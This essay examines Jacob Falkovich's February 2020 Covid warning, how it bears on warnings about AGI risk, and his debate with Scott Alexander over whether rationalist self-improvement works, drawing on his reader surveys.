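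In the Solstice speech, Speyer kept the tweet and the monastery but left out Falkovich's doubts about the lockdown.

### How early the warning was

A LessWrong user called DirectedEvolution later tried to grade Falkovich's warning against the New York Times's coverage from February 2020. In the first week of the month the paper ran 85 articles on the virus. The reviewer judged that only two of them really mattered, one about infection without symptoms and one, on 2 February, in which experts said a pandemic looked increasingly likely. Between 23 and 27 February it ran 108 articles, many of which acknowledged that a pandemic was coming. The reviewer concluded that the essay was roughly in step with the Times that week, and that as a warning it was less like seeing smoke than "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke". The reviewer found it valuable mainly as a message to the in-group, because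 it told rationalists what they should be doing.

Yarrow was harsher, calling the idea that LessWrong was early "a complete myth". On 25 February, two days before the essay, the CDC had told Americans to prepare for severe disruption and San Francisco had declared a state of emergency. The next day, Canada's health minister advised people to stockpile food and medicine. A poll in late January had already found 37% of Americans very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States.

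Some people in the wider community spoke up sooner. The forum discussion *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* cites a blog post of 30 January and a podcast of 3 February, and one contributor placed "Seeing the Smoke" among the later writing.

Falkovich's sale of shares is better evidence of foresight than his essay. He sold eight days before the CDC's warning, and according to DirectedEvolution's figures, the S&P 500 fell 32% between its February peak and its March low. The reviewer thought this was a convincing case of an amateur beating the market. But Falkovich told his readers about the sale only after prices had dropped, and people are more likely to mention the trades that worked. His December post on the new variant led some readers to make an options trade that, he admitted, "ended up losing all the money".

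### What one correct warning proves

A commenter on Putanumonit doubted that Covid would keep growing exponentially, since Ebola and other recent outbreaks had done so at first and then levelled off. On LessWrong, another reader recalled that early estimates of the death rate from swine flu in 2009 had been much too high. This reader wrote that people should move when they see smoke, but that nobody wants to evacuate skyscrapers whenever someone smells something that could be smoke.

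An example with invented numbers shows why these false alarms matter. Suppose that 20 outbreaks look alarming in their first two months, and two of them become pandemics. Ann warns about all 20, while Bob warns about four, including both pandemics. When Ann gives a warning, the chance of a pandemic is 2 in 20, the same as for any alarming outbreak, so her warning adds no information. When Bob gives one, the chance is 2 in 4. A reader who sees only one correct warning can't tell whether Ann or Bob wrote it, because both warned about both pandemics. To tell them apart, the reader would need to know about the 18 outbreaks that didn't become pandemics, for which Ann raised 18 false alarms and Bob raised two.

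Falkovich told his readers that he was not prone to panics, in effect calling himself a Bob. His record is too short to check this, because he started the blog in 2015, after the swine flu pandemic and the worst of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

Ann's warnings can still be worth acting on. If $100 of supplies would spare a household $2,000 worth of trouble in a pandemic (also invented figures), they are worth buying whenever the chance of a pandemic is above 5%. After a warning from Ann, it is 10%. One of Falkovich's readers recognized this at the time, writing that basic preparation was obviously correct but would very probably look foolish in six months. A lockdown costs far more than household supplies, so a government needs a more reliable forecaster than a household does.

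### From the virus to AI

A reader, Sammy Martin, connected the essay to AI in the top comment on LessWrong. He called the pandemic "partly a test run" that showed how people would behave, and what it would be like, if they faced a real existential risk. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people. Martin could imagine facing similar odds of a nuclear war or a "dangerously fast AGI takeoff" a few months ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and a takeoff is a rapid rise in its abilities.

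Yudkowsky had already applied the smoke experiment to AI in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", published in October 2017. He argued that a fire alarm matters mostly for social reasons. Smoke is already evidence of a fire, but once the alarm sounds, people know they won't look foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AGI, because after each advance respectable people would still be able to say that AGI was decades away. Two months later, Falkovich made a similar claim in his appeal for donations, that people would notice the approach of superintelligence very late, and in "Seeing the Smoke" he tried to provide such an alarm for Covid.

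The psychology is the strongest part of the comparison. Bystanders hold one another back most when signs of danger are ambiguous, as they are with AI. Someone who raises the alarm early also risks ridicule, as people in Silicon Valley who worried about Covid did in February 2020. But the experiment only shows that a calm crowd is weak evidence of safety. Everyone in the smoke-filled room could see the smoke, whereas many people who are calm about AI have looked at the arguments and see no signs of danger. Worrying about AI has also become much more respectable since 2017, so fear of looking odd now explains less of the remaining calm.

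Falkovich could also base his Covid warning on case counts, a doubling time and a death rate, with past epidemics as some guide to all three. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe, which would be the first of its kind. His readers could protect themselves from Covid for $100 without waiting for the government, but households cannot protect themselves from a superintelligence by buying supplies. Permission to worry about AI is therefore less useful to an individual, who can do little except give money or press for collective action.

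It took only weeks to find out whether Falkovich's Covid warning was right. It could take decades for a warning about AI, and if the worst happened, there might be nobody left to learn from it. This makes it tempting to use the Covid warning to lend credibility to warnings about AI, and a commenter on Yarrow's post noted that people do use such track records to support concern about AI. The commenter also argued that spotting a broad danger is very different from being right about its timing or mechanism.

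## Whether rationality can be trained, and what his reader surveys show

One correct warning about Covid is weak evidence that the same people will be right next time. A better reason to listen to rationalists would be that they have trained themselves to think well. Falkovich's *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?*, published on 8 December 2019, argued that such training works. It appeared less than three months before "Seeing the Smoke".

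### A world that has forgotten basketball practice

He began with a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up having forgotten that people can train at basketball. They play as well as they did the day before, but nobody practises and everyone assumes that talent is fixed. To explain why some players are better, geneticists credit hand-eye coordination and economists point to the salaries of professionals. A Nobel laureate who has catalogued the faults in people's jump shots reports that writing a book about them barely improved his own, and researchers recommend larger hoops.

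Then a woman who only wants to play better reads the papers. She learns that most people shoot too low and too flat, so she practises a higher release with more arc. Others join her. Passers-by ask why none of them hits every shot, and some of the group start to wonder whether the training helps at all.

Falkovich thought reasoning is in the same position. His laureate is a caricature of Daniel Kahneman, who was pessimistic about overcoming biases. When the podcaster Sam Harris asked him how people could overcome particular biases, Kahneman kept answering that psychologists had described them for decades and nothing had changed. Falkovich replied that Kahneman had mostly lectured to psychology students. As far as Falkovich knew, Kahneman had not worked as hard on a curriculum as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking and deciding.

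The story shows how experts could mistake an untrained skill for a fixed one. But it is persuasive because readers already know that jump shots improve with practice, and the dispute is over whether reasoning does too. A player also sees within a second whether the ball went in, while someone who chooses a career may wait years for the result and never find out how the alternative would have gone.

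In a revised text of *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?*, Falkovich defined improvement in terms of epistemic rationality (holding accurate beliefs) and instrumental rationality (acting to reach one's goals). He expected more accurate beliefs to lead to a better life, because "an accurate map gets you to where you're going".

Falkovich relied mainly on his own experience as evidence. He credited rationality with much of the "massive improvements" in his finances, friendships, love life and state of mind that followed his discovery of LessWrong. In the comments, he gave the example of using decision matrices, which score each option against several criteria, to choose where to work. He also thought rationality had led him to Bitcoin and polyamory.

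### Scott Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander had doubted such claims since April 2009, when he wrote *Extreme Rationality*. In it he considered only what LessWrong's techniques add to the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person. He had gained a great deal of mental clarity from them but could think of almost no practical benefits, such as money, status, popularity or scientific discovery. When another user asked LessWrong readers to list such benefits, only a handful replied.

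Alexander's main explanation was akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided is best. He compared willpower to the limiting reagent in a chemical reaction, since adding more rationality achieves nothing once willpower runs out. He also thought that most people already reason well enough about their own business, even if they reason wildly about politics. A good pool player doesn't solve differential equations before a shot and would probably play worse by trying. Success also depends on many other things, such as height, social skills and luck. He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to a perfect 1.

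Alexander proposed a self-test in which readers would count their conscious decisions for a week or a month, mark those where a LessWrong technique had at least a 33% chance of changing the outcome, and note whether they did what they had decided. After trying it for a few days, he found that he hardly ever used the techniques and did not reliably follow the conclusions when he did.

In a footnote, he added that he knew of successful people who had taken up rationality, but of nobody who had started out merely above average and become successful because of it. Years later, he told Falkovich in person that intelligence and motivation were the root cause of Falkovich's gains, and that Falkovich would have done equally well by applying them to some other philosophy of self-improvement.

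In a LessWrong comment on Falkovich's essay, Alexander argued that people have wanted money, status and love for thousands of years, so any technique for getting them that someone could find just by thinking for a while would probably have been found already. He said that evolution has also shaped the brain for these goals, and that doctors do badly on textbook probability problems about mammograms but usually cope with actual patients. He expected rationality to help most with subjects that neither evolution nor common sense has prepared people for, such as philosophy and charity.

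Falkovich answered that competition had not solved every problem. Few people have a strong incentive to help someone else build a happy relationship, and dating apps make money from users who stay single. He also thought the world was changing too fast for tradition to keep up. Alexander responded that self-help is itself a market, where anyone with a better method could earn money and status. Another reader suggested that self-help that doesn't work might be the most profitable kind because its customers come back.

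The best counterexample came from a commenter who pointed to trigger-action plans, in which a person decides in advance what they will do when a particular thing happens. The commenter said that this simple idea has a large effect in experiments, yet nobody had set it out clearly until 1999. Alexander granted that his argument might fail in this case. The example shows that a useful technique can go unnoticed for a very long time, though it doesn't show that rationalists will find more.

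### Bitcoin, and a correlation of 0.1

Falkovich and Alexander also disagreed about what would count as success, even when they looked at the same numbers. In Alexander's survey of readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, 15% of the 1,289 who had come from LessWrong had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% had made more than $100,000. LessWrong users had been discussing Bitcoin since early 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents. Alexander thought the community had barely needed to look for the opportunity, so he gave the community a C and himself an F.

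Falkovich gave both the community and himself an A. Two-thirds of the readers were under 30, many had no money to risk, and most had joined after the early discussions. He estimated that at most 1% of Americans had made $1,000 from cryptocurrency, so the readers had done at least ten times better. Programmers of the same age who had never read LessWrong would be a better comparison than Americans in general, because many of the readers were young people in technical jobs. The survey figures also don't show how many of the winners got the idea from LessWrong, or how much other readers lost.

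Falkovich used his survey data to reply to the guess of 0.1. About a quarter of the respondents had come from LessWrong, and the correlation between coming from there and income was −0.01. He raised all of their incomes by 25% in the data and redrew the chart, which looked almost identical. The correlation rose only to 0.02, and he calculated that reaching 0.1 would require tripling their incomes. A method could therefore make people 25% richer, which each of them would notice, without making the group stand out in the data.

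This result depends on how unequal the incomes were. If a 25% raise moves the correlation by only 0.03, the standard deviation of income (a measure of spread) must be several times the average, probably because a few people earned enormous sums. If the standard deviation equaled the average, the same raise would lift the correlation from 0 to about 0.1. So for any kind of success that is spread more evenly than income was in this survey, Alexander's 0.1 and Falkovich's 25% could describe the same benefit. The exercise also explains only how a gain could stay hidden, and the real incomes showed no gain.

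Falkovich expected people to improve by 25% over eight years, at 3% a year, and to be three times better off by the age of 55 if they started in college. The arithmetic is about right if the gains compound. Basketball suggests that gains level off, since a player who hits 40% of shots and improves by 3% every year for 35 years would end up hitting 113% of them, which is impossible.

He accepted that akrasia matters but thought it takes effect earlier than Alexander had supposed, by keeping most readers from trying the techniques at all. Only 7% of respondents to the latest LessWrong survey had attended a CFAR workshop, and only 20% had ever written a post. This is a good reason not to judge the training by the average reader. But the people who persist are likely to be unusually motivated, and Alexander thought motivation had caused the gains.

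### How far they came to agree

In the comments, Alexander explained that he had aimed his 2009 essay at people who expected miracles, such as becoming billionaires with minimal work or unifying physics after a couple of years of study. He took Falkovich to be claiming something like a 10% improvement after a decent amount of work. He was "less opposed" to that, especially if other methods took the same amount of work. He agreed that the community had improved his own life by giving him better friends and some good ideas. Falkovich said he didn't disagree with a lot of Alexander's reply.

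They still disagreed about whether any technique helps more than another hour of practicing the skill itself. A salesman gets better by trying to make sales, but Alexander did not count that as a rationalist method. He also worried that if advice such as "invest in index funds" counted, almost any good advice would. Another commenter thought that people surrounded by bad advice can gain a lot, while those whose family and friends already have good habits gain little.

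If rationality takes as much work as other methods and brings the same gain, it works, but nobody has a reason to prefer it. So Alexander could accept the modest claim and still believe that Falkovich would have done as well without LessWrong. Alexander offered to try an exercise for ten minutes a day over a few weeks to see whether it changed his mind. Falkovich suggested picking one from "Hammertime", a LessWrong user's 30-day course.

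### The review 13 months later

In January 2021, Falkovich reviewed and revised his own essay. He narrowed his claim to the idea that better beliefs lead to better lives, which excluded some CFAR techniques that he called "basically therapy packaged for skeptical nerds". In reply to the argument from competition, he added that making money from a simple investment is about as competitive as life gets, so if rationalists did well there, he expected easier gains in friendship, health and happiness.

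He wrote that the main thing missing from the original was selection bias. LessWrong readers score far above average on intelligence tests and tend to come from fields that reward analysis, so he added that nobody should conclude from their results that the training will work for many or most people. He also changed the basketball story, in which dedicated players originally talked about the amateur tournaments they had won. In the revision, their shots go in slightly more often, but the differences between players are much larger than the improvement.

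He had already written at length about who the training suits, in an essay published on his blog on 8 October 2020 as *The Path to Reason* and on LessWrong the next day as *The Treacherous Path to Rationality*. The month before, he had told Greenberg that "basically no people" have already decided to think more clearly and lack only the tools. The essay describes what puts people off.

Falkovich used "explicit reason" to mean gathering data, calculating and testing predictions, while watching for one's own biases. Beginners usually do worse with it than with intuition or copying their friends, because both work well in familiar situations. Other people then sneer at them for thinking they are clever. If they find the rationalist community, they meet odd beliefs and a social order in which arguing with Yudkowsky earns more respect than citing him. Some go on to distrust every feeling they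 can't justify, and their lives get worse. One young woman told Falkovich after three months that she wanted nothing more to do with rationalists, because ideas she had picked up from them, such as the idea that intelligence is hard to change, were causing her serious distress.

He thought people get through this by using reason to sharpen their intuition and social sense, without trying to replace either. Someone who reasons explicitly 1% of the time might aim for 3% or 5%, but not 90%. He expected only a few people to try, mostly those with the ability, the temperament and a group of like-minded friends.

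This addresses the selection problem that results from LessWrong readers may not apply to anyone else, but it doesn't resolve Alexander's doubt that the training caused even the successful people's success. If they needed high intelligence and persistence to finish, those traits become an even more likely explanation for how well they did afterwards.

### Startups, cryptocurrency and Covid as evidence

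In the review, Falkovich also cited new evidence from 2020. He wrote that a few rationalist friends had funded successful startups, several had earned more than $100,000 from cryptocurrency, and LessWrong had been early and accurate on most aspects of Covid. He added that rationalists had caught the virus much less often than any other community he knew.

None of this evidence separates the effects of training from those of selection. Falkovich mentioned friends who had succeeded without saying how many had tried, and clever, risk-tolerant people with some savings do better than average at startups and cryptocurrency anyway. He gave no figures for Covid cases, and people who can work from home and are happy to stay there would have caught it less often whatever they had read. Rationalists who judged the virus correctly did not always benefit. One LessWrong commenter was impressed by how well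 the community had understood Covid but had never thought of moving a pension out of shares, a mistake that cost little because prices recovered.

A fair test would include only people who want the training. Suppose 750 people apply for a year-long rationality course, and the organisers randomly assign 250 to the course, 250 to the same number of hours with a good coach or therapist, and 250 to a waiting list. Random assignment should make the three groups about equally intelligent and motivated. The researchers choose the outcomes in advance, perhaps income, forecasting accuracy and friends' ratings of how each person's life is going.

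If the people on the course do better than those on the waiting list, the course works. If they do no better than the people with a coach, Alexander was right that another method would have worked as well. For an outcome whose standard deviation equals its average, groups of 250 would give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference. To detect the 3% difference that Falkovich expected after one year, they would need over 17,000 people in each group. They could use fewer people if they measured how much each person had changed since the start, but they would probably still have to follow participants for years.

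### What the reader surveys show

Falkovich has run at least two surveys and reported no question about AI in either. The earlier one was a feedback form in *Make Putanumonit Great (for the first time)*, posted on 27 December 2016. He asked how much of the blog people had read and what they thought of its long posts, equations and speculative ideas. He explained that when 1,000 people read a post and five commented, he did not know what the other 995 thought. An optional form only partly solves that problem, because people who dislike a blog seldom fill in its survey.

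The later survey is more relevant to training. Falkovich opened it on 4 October 2019 and published the results 12 days later in *Polyamory is Rational(ist)*. He wanted to know why so many rationalists are polyamorous. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, 17% of American respondents said they preferred polyamory, while an estimated 5% of Americans practised some form of open relationship. He got 633 responses through his blog, LessWrong, Twitter and Facebook, 78% of them from straight men. He asked about people's involvement with rationalist writing and the community, the kind of relationship they preferred, and their ethics, religion, politics and habits of mind.

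Two of the questions measured whether people doubt their intuitions and believe they can overcome them. Falkovich expected committed rationalists to score higher, but he found no correlation between people's scores and their involvement. He called the result surprising and "evidence in favor of the skeptics", meaning people like Alexander who thought any such ability was innate. He left the result out of his essay defending self-improvement two months later.

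The survey isn't strong evidence, though. As Falkovich noted, the questions were about attitude more than skill. The answers also varied little, with every group's average between 5 and 7 on a scale from 2 to 8. The way people found the survey could also hide a real relationship. If some people follow Falkovich because they are rationalists and others because they distrust received opinion, the non-rationalists in his audience will question their intuitions more than non-rationalists elsewhere do.

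The results on ethics and polyamory were clearer. Half of the respondents least involved with rationality followed their moral intuitions without an explicit system, while a large majority of the most involved were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Three-quarters of the most involved respondents were polyamorous, and half of those had picked it up from other rationalists. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, only 26% of people who had been to a rationalist meetup preferred polyamory. The groups and years differ, but the gap suggests that Falkovich's survey overrepresented polyamorous people because he is polyamorous and he and his friends shared it.

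Falkovich admitted that he had too many polyamorous respondents, and he had warned that a survey taken at one moment can't establish causes. He still concluded that engaging with rationalists would "at least double" a person's chance of becoming polyamorous. A commenter on the LessWrong link to *Polyamory is Rational(ist)* read the results more carefully, saying that rationalists seemed hardly more likely than anyone else to choose polyamory on their own, but much more likely to let other rationalists persuade them. If that is right, the community changes how its members live mainly by passing on ideas, rather than by teaching them to reason for themselves.

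### A hearing on AI

Falkovich connected all this to AI only briefly. In *The Treacherous Path to Rationality*, he wrote that most newcomers leave when they hear that AI may kill everyone within a decade and that people who outsmart it or freeze their brains could live forever. At the end, he hoped that the community's record on Covid would make outsiders slightly more willing to listen to "the next nerd". He added that if they thought society had handled Covid badly, rationalists had "some more things to tell you". AI is the obvious candidate for one of those things, though he did not name it there.

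The commenter with the pension was willing to listen to rationalists on weird subjects if they are right about them more often than other people, but doubted that their reasoning had done anyone much good personally. Outsiders can likewise separate whether rationalists are worth listening to from whether rationality has improved their lives. If LessWrong only attracts people who already reason well, those people deserve as much of a hearing as if it had taught them.

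Falkovich also suggested that rationalists take up causes like AI safety because they ignore social reality. He joked that people who do so risk becoming "Soylent-drinking, AI-safety-donating" rationalists, and he tested the idea in his 2019 reader survey by asking about strange eating habits, such as chewing coffee beans or drinking oil. Tolerance for weirdness correlated with polyamory but not with involvement in rationality. This was a crude test of independence from the crowd, but the only one he tried.
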